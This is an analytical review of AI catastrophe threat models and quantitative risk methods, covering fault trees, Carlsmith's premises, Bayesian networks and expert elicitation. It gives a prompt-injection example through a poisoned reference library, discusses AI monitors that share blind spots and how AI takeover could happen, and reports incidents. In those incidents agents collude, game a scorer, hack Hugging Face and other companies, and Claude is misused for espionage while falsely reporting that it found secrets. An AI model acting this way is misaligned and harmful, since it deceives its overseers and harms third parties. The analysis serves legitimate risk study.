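| Total | 10% | 5% | 4% | 2% |

For simplicity, the totals assume that at most one of the three happens. Researcher C fears AI takeover most and researcher D fears a coup most, and their estimates for takeover differ by a factor of 16. Yet both expect better tests to halve every risk on the list. Each pathway's probability is a product that includes the probability of the shared step, so halving that step's probability halves the product, whatever the other numbers are.

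The shared step has to be necessary in every pathway. *AI-enabled coups* describes other ways to seize power, such as keeping the strongest systems for a few insiders, which a test for hidden goals would not stop. Once D included those pathways, the test would therefore reduce D's estimate of the total risk from coups by less than half.

C and D could also disagree about how much to spend on the tests. The tests lower C's estimate of the risk by five percentage points and D's by only two, so D might prefer to spend the money on a measure that works against every kind of coup. The method can show that a countermeasure is useful on both views, but how much to spend on it still depends on their weights.

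### What two models of AI takeover include

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a fault tree for takeover by an AI that improves itself. Near the top are six conditions, and all of them must hold:

- an AI can reach superintelligence by improving itself;
- people build an AI able to start the process;
- people fail to contain it;
- people fail to give it safe goals;
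- the AI doesn't develop safe goals by itself;
- nothing deters it from acting on its unsafe goals.

Lower branches give more detail. For example, people could build the first self-improving AI with a new design or by emulating a human brain. Emulation would require scanning a brain, turning the scan into a digital description, and running the result. Barrett and Baum also added countermeasures such as research review boards and marked the events each one could influence. They gave no probabilities, because many of the quantities were too uncertain to estimate without much more research.

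The most instructive feature is a gate they labelled "AND/OR?". They list four kinds of safety measure that developers could build into an AI before it starts to improve itself: safe goals, stable goals, openness to training along the way, and anything else. They did not know whether one of these would be enough or whether developers would need all four. Suppose each has an independent 30% chance of failing. If one working measure is enough, the probability that safety fails is 0.8% (0.3⁴), because all four must fail. If developers need all four, it is 76% (1 − 0.7⁴), because safety fails if any one of them does. Two experts who agree on how reliable each measure is could still give probabilities of failure that differ by a factor of more than 90 if they disagree about the gate.

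Whether steps are joined by "and" or "or" is easy to get wrong, and it can also be uncertain. Barrett and Baum write that containment fails if limits on the AI's growth fail *or* if containment of the finished superintelligence fails. In the next sentence, they write that the AI gains its decisive advantage if it becomes superintelligent *and* nobody contains it. If each defence has a 30% chance of failing, the overall chance of failure is 51% on the first reading and 9% on the second.

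*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) links six premises in a single chain with no alternative paths. The table gives Carlsmith's estimate for each premise.

| Premise | Probability | A main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Capable, planning AI that understands power becomes possible and affordable | 65% | AI progress may be slower |
| People have strong incentives to build it | 80% | Collections of specialised systems may do the same work |
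| Systems that won't seek power are much harder to build than attractive ones that will | 40% | Training against visible power-seeking may go a long way |
| Power-seeking causes more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Earlier warnings may lead people to act |
| It permanently disempowers nearly everyone | 40% | People may correct the problem even after heavy damage |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | The AI systems may create a good future |

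The product is 5.1%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. When he tried low and high values for every premise, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He treats the numbers as unstable and says he offers them mainly to make disagreement more productive. Other researchers have used the premises without the numbers. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) matches its claims to the premises, so a reader can see which evidence bears on which part of the argument.

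The two models describe different catastrophes, though both involve AI taking power. Barrett and Baum require an AI that improves itself until it is superintelligent, while Carlsmith requires neither rapid self-improvement nor a single dominant system. Barrett and Baum also assume, without endorsing the view, that losing control to AI isn't a catastrophe in itself and that the AI must go on to do something disastrous. Carlsmith thinks losing control is almost certainly a catastrophe if people didn't choose it. A future in which superintelligent AI rules over contented people could therefore count as a catastrophe in his model but not in theirs.

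Neither model includes misuse. Carlsmith also leaves out harm from misaligned AI that doesn't seek power, and does not compare countermeasures. A low probability in either model is therefore no reason to dismiss coups, engineered pandemics or gradual disempowerment.

### What two broader models include

Chin's analysis is broader, with one flowchart for each of six risks: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, sudden loss of control, gradual loss of control, environmental harm and international conflict. Each flowchart shows where people could intervene, either upstream (before or while the technology is developed) or downstream (once it is in use or has started to do harm).

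The defences appear at very different points in the charts. For biological weapons, developers could limit what a biological design tool can do, and health authorities could make a pandemic less deadly. For sudden loss of control, nearly all the measures are upstream, such as halting development when AI nears dangerous levels of automated research. For gradual loss of control, most are downstream, where a single developer has much less influence.

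Chin's charts have no probabilities, and each shows only one scenario. For example, the biological chart covers a design tool but not a chatbot that helps a novice. The chart for sudden loss of control comes from a work of fiction, and Chin acknowledges that some readers may find its details unrealistic. The charts are good starting points for discussion, but someone who rejects one scenario has not rejected the whole threat model.

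*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure for finding and rating many pathways from a particular AI system to harm. Assessors look at the system's abilities, specialist knowledge, and access to tools and other systems, and at the parts of society it could affect. They work forwards from the system to possible harms and backwards from harms to the features that would make them possible.

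In one example, an AI assistant can add outside documents to its own reference library. An attacker slips in a document with hidden instructions, which the assistant stores and later retrieves when answering a routine question. The assistant then sends private data to someone who should not have it. The assessor records the starting ability, the first hazard, the steps in between, how the problem spreads, the final hazard and the kind of harm.

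To find less obvious threats, assessors also imagine one feature at its highest plausible level while the others stay the same, and look for new harms this would allow. They then rate likelihood and severity in broad bands, often a factor of ten wide, and write down their evidence and assumptions. Wisakanto and colleagues accept that broad coverage means analysing each pathway in less detail. Their method should therefore be better at finding threats missing from a portfolio than at settling a dispute like the one between A and B.

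| Model | Threats covered | Form | Probabilities | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrett and Baum | Takeover by self-improving AI | Fault tree with countermeasures | None | Misuse, takeover by AI that doesn't improve itself |
| Carlsmith | Takeover by power-seeking AI | Chain of six premises | One for each premise | Misuse, other kinds of misalignment, countermeasures |
| Chin | Six broad risks | Flowcharts with defences | None | Other scenarios for each risk |
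| Wisakanto and colleagues | Any threat from the system under assessment | Forward and backward pathways | Broad bands | Depth on single pathways |

### Long chains and low totals

Critics of long arguments like Carlsmith's say that multiplying many probabilities makes almost any conclusion look unlikely. People hesitate to call any step nearly certain, so every extra step lowers the total too far. Suppose a disaster needs ten steps and each really has a 99% chance of following from the last. The disaster then has about a 90% chance, but someone who never goes above 90% for any step would calculate at most about 35%.

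*Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* also objected to the direction of Carlsmith's argument. Carlsmith broke down the conditions for catastrophe, but he could instead have broken down what people must achieve to be safe. Eli noted that Soares had similarly objected that catastrophe may need only one of several things to go wrong.

A cautious forecaster can end up optimistic or pessimistic depending on whether she lists the steps needed for catastrophe or for safety. If she thinks catastrophe needs five steps and gives each an 80% chance, she puts the chance of catastrophe at 33% (0.8⁵). If she instead thinks safety needs five steps and gives each 80%, she puts the chance of safety at 33% and the chance of catastrophe at 67%.

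In the online discussion *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith replied that leaving a claim whole can also mislead, because it hides how many things must be true. He also wrote a version with three premises, whose probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20% again give about 5%. This is a weak check, because he already knew his first answer and deliberately kept the versions consistent. A more informative test would give the long version to one group, the short version to another and a version about safety to a third, and compare their totals.

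Carlsmith points out that AI could cause this kind of catastrophe even if some of his premises were false, so a chain's total may also be too low. Someone might deploy a dangerous system out of curiosity, for example, without any strong incentive. If his probabilities for the premises are right, their product is therefore a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI. A fault tree can include an OR branch for each exception, but nobody can be sure of having found them all.

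### Steps that depend on one another

Multiplying the probabilities of two failures gives the probability of both only if the failures are independent. Suppose a company uses two AI monitors, and each misses 10% of attacks. If their mistakes are unrelated, 1% of attacks get past both. If the monitors are built on similar models with the same blind spots, the second might miss half the attacks that the first misses, and 5% would get past both.

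Carlsmith allows for dependence by estimating the probability of each premise on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. That assumption can be hard to keep in mind. His 40% for permanent disempowerment applies to a world in which AI has already caused more than $1 trillion of damage. Someone who pictured today's world instead might answer 5%, which would reduce the total from 5.1% to 0.6%. A and B should therefore check that they have imagined the same earlier steps before they argue about the last one. Analysts can also allow for dependence with Bayesian networks, which are diagrams that show how the probability of each event depends on others.

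AI adds a harder form of dependence, because an AI system may respond to the defences. Engineers can work out how often a power grid fails from the failure rates of its generators and transformers. Wisakanto and colleagues argue that nobody can break a modern AI model into parts in the same way, and that it may discover routes to failure that its designers never considered. If a tree shows three ways out of a secure computer system and engineers block them all, a capable AI might look for a fourth. The tree would then list only blocked routes, so it would be a poor guide to the remaining risk.

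Jackson and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about classical methods, which rely on people identifying most kinds of failure in advance. This is a stronger reason to doubt a low estimate of total risk than to reject the diagram. Blocking known pathways is still worthwhile, and analysts can add a branch for unknown ones, as Barrett and Baum did in several places. The branch keeps readers from mistaking the known pathways for the whole risk, but it doesn't measure the unknown part.

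### Harms without a clear trigger

Chin describes environmental harm from data centres as a continuous process without a single triggering event, unlike a blackout, which starts when the power goes off. International conflict is hard to break into steps for a different reason. Chin names a destabilised world as the hazard but says that any event could set off the war, so the pathway has almost nothing between the hazard and the war.

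Gradual disempowerment is probably the hardest threat model to break into steps. Chin reduces it to three stages: generally capable AI, the replacement of human labour, and the loss of autonomy. But Kulveit and colleagues describe a loop in which replacing workers leads to more replacement. An ordinary fault tree cannot show a loop, because every line leads towards the top event. Koessler and Schuett doubt that fault trees and event trees are enough on their own for catastrophic AI risks, because economic, political and social factors interact. They recommend causal maps, which include interactions between events.

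Analysts could still use a fault tree if they replaced the slow process with a measurable condition and a date. The top event might be that by 2045 taxes on wages supply less than a tenth of a large democracy's revenue and its government has stopped holding competitive elections. They could then work back to the laws, business decisions and AI abilities this would require. This definition would leave out part of the original threat model, since a country might keep its elections after voters had lost any real influence. But researchers who say gradual disempowerment is likely would have to say what they expect to see, and sceptics could dispute a specific prediction.

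### Disputes about which tree to draw

The choice of steps can decide an argument before anyone estimates a probability. If MIRI and Christiano both filled in Barrett and Baum's fault tree, Christiano might give it a low probability because his scenarios don't need one AI to improve itself into superintelligence, and the tree has no place for his "whimper" scenario. An observer would then underestimate how worried he is.

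People can also agree on a tree because its steps are vague. "People fail to regain control" could mean that an AI hides for years and then strikes, or that everyone can see the problem but no country will switch its systems off first. Two researchers who both gave the step 40% would seem to agree, even if one wanted tools that detect deception and the other wanted a treaty. Dividing the step would reveal the difference. But each division lengthens the chain, which brings back the problem of low totals. It therefore makes sense to divide a step only if doing so would change someone's estimate or choice of countermeasure.

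The best protection is for people with different threat models to each draw a tree before seeing anyone else's. They can then look for steps that appear in several trees or in only one, and for gates that are AND in one tree and OR in another. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) similarly recommends that outside reviewers of a company's safety claims analyse the risk pathways themselves and compare their results with the developer's.

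Each person should also estimate how much of the total risk their tree leaves out. That share can be large, as the answers for "other" in the 2020 survey showed. If someone puts most of the risk outside the tree, arguing about the numbers inside it will do little to change their mind.

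## Putting numbers on risk pathways

Carlsmith's six probabilities were one person's judgement. Two groups of researchers now want to base such figures on records of past harm, tests of AI models and estimates from several experts. They object that AI companies set thresholds for what a model can do, and that these thresholds show where harm might come from but not how much to expect. Aviation regulators instead limit how often failures may happen. In the US, a fault that would prevent a plane from flying and landing safely must occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

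### Six steps from a scenario to a yearly loss

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe a procedure with six steps:

1. Choose scenarios, each combining an attacker, a target and a kind of attack.
2. Break each scenario into quantities that someone can estimate.
3. Estimate those quantities for a world in which attackers get no real help from AI.
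4. Choose tests of AI models that bear on each quantity.
5. Ask experts how each quantity would change if attackers had a model that could pass tests of a given difficulty.
6. Combine the answers by simulation into a range for the total harm.

The team then tried the procedure on cyberattacks. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by a leading state, and measured all harm in dollars. They favoured attacks that had often happened before and that AI seemed likely to make easier.

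Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware attacks on small firms. In this scenario, a criminal group of about ten people copies the data of a firm with 75 to 250 employees, locks the originals and demands payment. The expected yearly loss is the number of groups, times the attempts each group makes, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the damage from a success. Murray and colleagues broke down the chance of success by stage of the attack and assumed that failure at any stage stops the attack.

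The table gives their estimates without AI.

| Quantity | Most likely value | Range (5th to 95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 1 to 40 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 75 to 500 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 6.4% | Each stage has its own range |
| Average ransom paid per success | $165,000 | $50,000 to $400,000 |
| Recovery cost per success | $650,000 | $300,000 to $1.5 million |

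The damage from one success comes to about $0.8 million, so the yearly loss is

10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million.

The figure of ten groups shows how much judgement goes into such a baseline. Murray and colleagues started with about 700 criminal outfits that use ransomware supplied by others. They assumed that a third were groups of this size, that 40% of those attacked firms like these, and that 40% of the remainder both copied and locked the data. They then counted only the roughly 29% that would break in by the route the scenario describes. Combining the low ends of the ranges for the number of groups and the attempts per group gives 75 attempts a year, while combining the high ends gives 20,000. Neither extreme is likely, but the estimate is already very uncertain before anyone considers AI.

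Murray and colleagues could at least check the result against outside data. If everyone in the ransomware business earned as much per person as these groups, ransoms worldwide would total about $600 million a year. The analytics company Chainalysis put the actual total for 2024 at $813 million. The comparison rests on a rough guess that 3,000 people work in the business, but nobody could make even this kind of check for an AI takeover.

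The team linked AI to the scenario using two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, with 40 tasks each. BountyBench's tasks involve flaws found in real software. In October 2025 the best scores were about 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench. The team preferred benchmarks to trials with people because they are cheap and anyone can repeat them on a new model. Some of the links are weak. For example, the team used Cybench as a proxy for ransom size, but concedes that ransom size may have little to do with either benchmark.

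For the fifth step, the team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The experts considered AI models at five levels of ability, each defined by the hardest task the model could solve. For every quantity at each level, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. With ten quantities, this meant 50 sets of estimates per person. They then discussed their answers online and, working alone, made all the estimates again. Because this process takes weeks or months, the team used an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play five invented experts, and relied only on their estimates for the effect of AI in the other eight scenarios.

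The last step is a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs. Each repetition picks one expert, draws a value for each quantity from the range that expert gave, and multiplies the values to get a yearly loss. After thousands of repetitions, the results show how likely different losses are, given what the experts believe. Using one expert at a time preserves the links between that expert's estimates, since someone who expects AI to attract many more attackers may also expect more of them to succeed.

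In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated loss was higher with the AI of late 2025 than without AI. It was lower in the other two, espionage by a leading state and ransomware attacks on large firms. The simulated experts reasoned that unreliable AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. Their ranges were also narrower than the baseline's, which removed some of the very large losses and lowered the average, so part of the decrease may come from the procedure. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions and offer them as a starting point for criticism.

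### Asking whether risk has crossed a threshold

An expected loss is useful for comparing scenarios, but a regulator may need to know whether the chance of a particular disaster has become too high. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), Krystal Jackson, Deepika Raman and their co-authors propose using a Bayesian network to answer that question. Each variable in the network has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the variables that affect it. When someone learns the value of one variable, they can update the probabilities of the others.

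Murray and colleagues also use a Bayesian network, but theirs is simplified and built to calculate a single total. Jackson's network would include defences as separate variables, and a regulator could use it to track how close the risk is to a limit as new evidence arrives.

Suppose a regulator wants to keep the chance of a $1 billion cyberattack in the coming year below 5%. In a small network for this example, the chance depends on whether a new AI model can carry out most of an attack by itself and how good the defences are.

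| | Weak defences | Strong defences |
|---|---|---|
| The model can't run most of an attack | 4% | 1% |
| The model can | 20% | 5% |

The regulator starts with a 30% chance that the model has this ability and a 60% chance that defences are strong. If the model has the ability, the risk is 0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 5% = 11%. If it doesn't, the risk is 2.2%. The overall risk is therefore

0.3 × 11% + 0.7 × 2.2% ≈ 4.8%,

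which is just within the limit.

The model then passes a test that 90% of models with the ability and 20% of models without it would pass. By Bayes' rule, the chance that it has the ability rises from 30% to 0.27/(0.27 + 0.14), or about 66%. This raises the risk to 8%, above the limit. If companies improved their security until the chance of strong defences was 90%, the risk would fall to 4.7%. The regulator can therefore compare restricting the model with paying for better defences, and people who disagree with the 8% figure can say which entry they would change.

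Larger networks need far more numbers. A yes-or-no variable affected by two other yes-or-no variables needs four probabilities, as in the table, but one affected by ten needs 1,024. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* calls for a large set of variables, and little data is available to fill such tables.

A standard Bayesian network also can't contain loops, though some threat models involve them. Attackers and defenders respond to each other, and in gradual disempowerment, replacing some workers leads to replacing more. An analyst could represent a loop by giving each year its own copy of the variables, with each year's values affecting the next year's, but that would multiply the number of estimates again.

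### What the 2026 workshop left open

Jackson, Raman and Murray later worked together on a workshop for 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and AI governance. The report on the results, which Jackson and colleagues published in 2026, covers only catastrophic misuse in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, plus some kinds of loss of control. Since the people behind both methods wrote the report, its support for modelling is weak evidence that modelling works. Its list of unsolved problems is more convincing, because the authors had little reason to exaggerate them.

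A model of nine attacks leaves out every other attack, so its total is probably a lower bound on the risk. A lower bound can help a company decide which defence to buy first, but it can't show that a product is safe. Researchers haven't agreed on how many scenarios are enough even in cybersecurity, where they have detailed catalogues of past attacks, and they have no comparable record for loss of control.

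Adding detail does not necessarily make a model more accurate. Some participants doubted that current data justify complicated models, since every extra step needs another estimate and the result may look more precise than the evidence allows. Murray and colleagues warn that when experts estimate narrow steps, each may picture a different method of attack, so the combined figure may not correspond to any attack that could happen.

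Quantities in a model can also rise together. Five quantities form ten pairs that might be correlated, and ten form 45. Most current models assume the quantities are independent, although an AI that is good at one part of an attack will often be good at others. Suppose AI has an even chance of tripling each of the four quantities in the ransomware scenario and otherwise leaves it unchanged. If the four are independent, each doubles on average and the expected loss rises 16-fold (2⁴). If AI triples either all four or none, the expected loss rises 41-fold ((1 + 81)/2). Murray and colleagues allow for some of this correlation by linking the quantities to the same tests and drawing each set of values from one expert.

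Validation is harder still because nobody has records of AI catastrophes to check a model against, as insurers have for floods. Jackson and colleagues discuss some partial checks, such as changing one input at a time to see which ones affect the answer most, and finding out whether the most important inputs stay the same when different experts supply the numbers. These checks can reveal instability, but a stable model may still be wrong. Researchers can also test single steps. In an uplift trial, for example, they could give an AI model to some novices but not others, and compare the difference in success with the risk model's estimate.

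Someone then has to keep the risk models up to date. Participants generally thought that a major new AI model or a new kind of attack should prompt a revision, regardless of schedule. Murray and colleagues' figures for "current" AI, for example, describe AI models that are now a year old. Participants also worried that the field lacks the resources to keep up.

The participants did not settle who should do this work. Some wanted AI developers to build the first version and outside evaluators to challenge it. They also warned against letting one organisation help a developer with a model and later audit it. Some liked the example of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which brings together the work of many independent modelling groups. But governments have pressed the IPCC to be cautious, and AI companies would have similar reasons to prefer low estimates.

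Outsiders would also need information that companies may not want to publish. Participants supported sharing a risk model's broad findings widely and giving the details of its scenarios, numbers and structure only to trusted technical bodies. Companies could report incidents to a neutral organisation, as people in aviation do through a system run by NASA. They might need legal protection for reporting a danger before fixing it.

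### How several models can support agreement

Participants came closest to agreement on using several models instead of a single standard one. Different decisions need different models. A regulator deciding whether a risk exceeds a limit needs an accurate estimate near that limit, while a company choosing between defences needs to know how each one interrupts an attack. Even for a single decision, nobody knows which assumptions are right, so comparing models can be safer than trusting one.

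If models with different assumptions give similar results, each result becomes more credible, but only if the models are independent. Two teams that consult the same nine experts, or the same AI model, will tend to repeat the same mistakes. Companies may do the same when they copy one another's safety frameworks.

When results differ, modellers can look for the assumption responsible. Murray and colleagues did this when they compared estimates from human and simulated experts for the ransomware scenario. The human estimates sometimes implied a total loss more than ten times as high. Yet the two groups nearly agreed on the probabilities, with the simulated estimates within 6% of the human ones on average. The gap came from the unbounded quantities, such as the number of attackers and the cost of an attack, where the simulated estimates were up to 70% lower. Such gaps multiply, so three quantities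 that were each 70% too low would reduce the total by a factor of 37 (1/0.3³). To resolve the difference, researchers would therefore study how AI changes the number and cost of attacks before studying whether it makes each attack more likely to succeed.

Two models may also lead to the same decision even when their estimates of total losses differ. In this invented example, one model predicts losses of $200 million a year from a kind of cyberattack, and another predicts $2 billion. The table shows how much each of three countermeasures would save if used alone.

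| Countermeasure | Saving, $200 million model | Saving, $2 billion model |
|---|---|---|
| Faster repair of software flaws | 40%, or $80 million | 30%, or $600 million |
| Tested backups | 25%, or $50 million | 20%, or $400 million |
| Customer screening by AI developers | 10%, or $20 million | 15%, or $300 million |

Repairs rank first, backups second and screening third in both models. A government that could afford only one measure would choose repairs whichever model it trusted. But if each measure cost $60 million a year, only repairs would be worthwhile under the first model, while all three would be worthwhile under the second. The government would still need a better estimate of the total before setting a budget.

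Agreement of this kind is fairly easy to reach within one scenario, because the loss is calculated by multiplying factors together, so cutting any one factor by 30% cuts the total by 30%. If the models differed only in the number of attackers, they would always produce the same rankings.

If models agree on how to rank the measures against a threat, that can help researchers agree on how to respond to it, but it helps much less in deciding which threat should come first. Suppose one measure would remove 30% of the risk from cyberattacks and another would remove 30% of the risk from engineered pandemics. Which measure prevents more harm depends on the total risk from each threat, and models may differ tenfold on those totals.

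Combining different models' totals for AI risk is harder than combining weather forecasts. Weather forecasters often average several models and give more weight to those with better track records. Jackson and colleagues mention this as an example to follow, but no model of AI catastrophe has a track record, so the weights would have to come from judgement. If every model had equal weight, a group could influence the average by submitting several versions of its own model.

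### Whether modelling brings experts together

Murray and colleagues hope that published numbers will let experts pinpoint where they disagree and improve the estimates together. Their comparison of human and simulated experts supports the idea that numbers help pinpoint disagreements, but there is much less evidence that experts will improve the estimates together.

The nine human experts disagreed far more about quantities than about probabilities, partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while the number of attackers has no such limit. But their disagreement about quantities also grew with the difficulty of the tasks the imagined AI could do. It was greatest for abilities that AI did not yet have, which matter most for future catastrophes.

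The result also depends heavily on who supplies the estimates. In an earlier paper, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), Murray and others say that modellers have to rely on experts for now because precedents are lacking. Wisakanto and colleagues concede that their own ratings depend on the assessor's judgement. If FRI's concerned participants and its sceptics each filled in the same model of AI takeover, they would probably produce very different totals, and comparing their estimates would show where they disagreed without showing who was right.

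Individual experts can also misunderstand the task or be too sure of themselves. One of the nine gave an estimate for attackers with AI that was only a third of the baseline figure for attackers without it, which they had apparently overlooked. Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their answers were far from the group's average, as they might if they took the disagreement seriously. The correlation between distance and width was 0.8 for one expert but only 0.08, or almost none, for another.

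Experts may also agree because they have all seen the same starting figure. In the cyber study, each baseline was nearly complete when an expert reviewed it, and the team acknowledges that this could have pulled the reviewer's estimates towards its own. To test whether a reviewer would notice errors, the team falsified three of the 12 probabilities it sent to one reviewer, along with the reasons given for them. The reviewer objected to all three. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because a reviewer who misses 30% of errors would still catch all three about a third of the time (0.7³ ≈ 34%).

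Simulated experts make modelling much cheaper, but their agreement is hard to interpret. Their answers varied less than those of the human experts, perhaps because five characters played by one AI model share its assumptions. Some of their answers were also inconsistent, in that they estimated that a less capable AI would add more risk than a more capable one. The close match on probabilities comes from one scenario, and no human panel estimated the effect of AI in the other eight.

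Asking an AI model how dangerous AI models are is also somewhat circular. Jackson and colleagues warn that as models become more capable and more aware of being evaluated, their estimates may become biased or even strategic. Policymakers might also distrust estimates from an AI that they would accept from a person. Simulated experts therefore seem better suited to finding questions for a human panel than to replacing that panel.

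The most direct way to test whether modelling builds consensus would be to measure how far experts agree before and after they use a model. Murray and colleagues report how much the nine experts' estimates varied, but not whether the variation shrank between the two rounds. Any reduction could have come from the discussion, because the experts had the model in both rounds. Jackson and colleagues do not list a before-and-after measurement among their research priorities. The case that modelling builds consensus therefore rests mainly on reasoning and on examples from other industries.

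In a fair test, experts would first estimate the risk and rank the countermeasures. Half of them, chosen at random, would then work through a model together, while the other half spent the same time in ordinary discussion. If the first group's rankings converged more than the second group's, the model would be part of the reason. The researchers would also need to check that people had not simply copied the model's starting figures.

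Modelling could also distort a portfolio by drawing attention to threats that are easy to quantify. Murray and colleagues want their method to work for cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation and loss of control. They don't claim that it suits slower harms that spread through society, such as disruption of the labour market. They also acknowledge that loss of control has no ordinary baseline without AI. New kinds of attack are difficult to model too, because their baseline is zero and AI's effect can't be expressed as a multiple of zero.

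The example with the best human evidence, ransomware attacks on small firms, is far from catastrophic. In the model, about 128 successful attacks a year cause about $102 million of damage. Even a hundredfold increase would mean about $10 billion from many separate incidents, each of which could still fall far below California's $1 billion threshold for a single incident. The team's scenario of a state cutting off power to about a million customers is closer to the disasters that concern most researchers, but only simulated experts estimated how AI would change it.

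A funder who compared threats only by their modelled losses would give nothing to gradual disempowerment, even though nobody had estimated its risk at zero. Workshop participants suggested that where data are poor, modellers should combine several weak sources and aim for an estimate accurate to within roughly a factor of ten. A funder could ask for such a rough range for every threat on the list, including unmodelled ones, and state beside each modelled total which scenarios it leaves out.

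## What incidents and experiments show about rival threat models

The sceptics in FRI's 2023 study said that demonstrations would persuade them more than long theoretical arguments. Both sides have since had several real events to examine. But an event can reduce their disagreement only if it was more likely under one side's threat model than under the other's.

An event favours one threat model over another only to the extent that it was more likely under that model, however frightening it was. If an observer thinks two models are equally likely to be right, and then something happens that had a probability of 0.6 under the first and 0.5 under the second, the odds between them become 0.6 to 0.5, or about 55:45. If the second probability had been 0.1, the odds would have become about 86:14.

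People should also write down these probabilities beforehand, because almost anyone can make an event fit their views afterwards. Hardly anyone did this for the best-known cases of 2025 and 2026, so the probabilities given for them here are illustrative.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well AI agents could exploit software flaws, and each agent was meant to work alone. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found an unauthorised way to exchange messages, and that about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face. The instructions allowed only one way of solving each task, and for perhaps 30% to 40% of the tasks that way was impossible. Agents with impossible tasks tried to trick the automatic scorer into passing them, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly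 to find clues about how the scorer worked. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task.

Investigators who worked at OpenAI for six days and read raw records found that many agents already had a way to produce the answers to the test and wanted to make their cheating look legitimate. Early accounts had the motive slightly wrong. For example, Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents were looking for the answers.

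The incident is most relevant to the step in which AI systems act against their developers' wishes, but also to threat models that involve many AI systems, such as Christiano's "bang". Of 533 agents that were exchanging messages as the attack grew, over 90% soon joined it. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one model, so this was closer to one bad decision repeated hundreds of times than to hundreds of independent ones. This should worry any company that relies on copies of a model to monitor one another.

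The incident provides much less evidence about whether people could regain control of AI that resisted them. The attack had faded by 12 July largely because many of the agents' runs had ended and it had yielded little of use. The investigators' agreement with OpenAI also did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. People who disagree about AI takeover would probably answer both questions very differently.

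NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026) reports that Cotra, one of the investigators, compared the attack with incidents from six months earlier and felt it was "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", by a route that starts with taking over the AI company. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, blames the company for neglecting basic engineering that would have prevented the attack. She thinks talk of autonomous AI helps OpenAI avoid responsibility. Olson (2026), in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, similarly objects to words such as "wanting".

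OpenAI's own account supports part of Khlaaf's case. The company reported that it had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). But Joshua Achiam, formerly of OpenAI, said the real problem is the insecure software that civilisation runs on, according to Transformer's *A secret AI framework won’t work*.

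How much the attack should change anyone's mind depends on which two views they compare. If someone who sees AI as a controllable tool, as some of Field's respondents did, had given an attack like this a probability of 0.1, and someone who fears takeover had given it 0.6, the attack would move even odds between their views to 86:14 in favour of the takeover view. But an engineer who shared Khlaaf's opinion of OpenAI's security might well have said 0.5. The attack would move even odds between her view and the takeover view only to 55:45.

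Those two people can also both be right. The attack required both agents that broke the rules and a company that left them room to, so either better training or better isolation could have prevented it. They disagree about whether isolation will still work on much more capable AI, which this attack could not show.

Other incidents narrow the possible explanations a little. Enikos' *Η Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη αρχίζει να ξεφεύγει από τον ανθρώπινο έλεγχο*, a Greek account of a New York Times analysis, describes OpenAI agents that began with ordinary data collection and went on to take over an abandoned programming wiki. Such behaviour can therefore arise outside hacking tests. Transformer's *The AI slowdown is coming* reports that Anthropic's models had also hacked into other companies during internal tests, and that nobody noticed for months. That makes it harder to blame OpenAI alone, although carelessness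 across the industry could still be the cause.

The attack is even less useful for distinguishing between the technical causes in DeepMind's review. Tunguz (2026), an investor, points out that specification gaming, goal misgeneralisation and the pursuit of useful intermediate goals all fit the facts. To choose between them, researchers would need to know how the model was trained.

Commentators also disagreed about what to conclude from the limited damage. The economist Tyler Cowen found it somewhat reassuring. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* replied that the edge of a hurricane may bring only light rain. A mild first incident is likely whether the danger will grow or stay small, so it is weak evidence for either view. The same post called the attack entirely predictable, and anyone who had expected it should hardly have changed their views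 when it happened.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers had used its Claude model to try to spy on about 30 organisations, and had got into a small number of them. Anthropic believed that the Chinese state sponsored the group. It estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, while people made a few important decisions in each operation. Claude's output sometimes included false reports of finding secrets.

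This case is evidence about the early steps of misuse. It shows that capable attackers will use a commercial model, that the model's safeguards can fail, and that AI can do much of the labour of an intrusion. It does not show how an intrusion would become a catastrophe, since stealing documents is very different from cutting off a region's electricity. It also gives little evidence of what amateurs could do with AI, because these attackers could choose targets and run an operation themselves.

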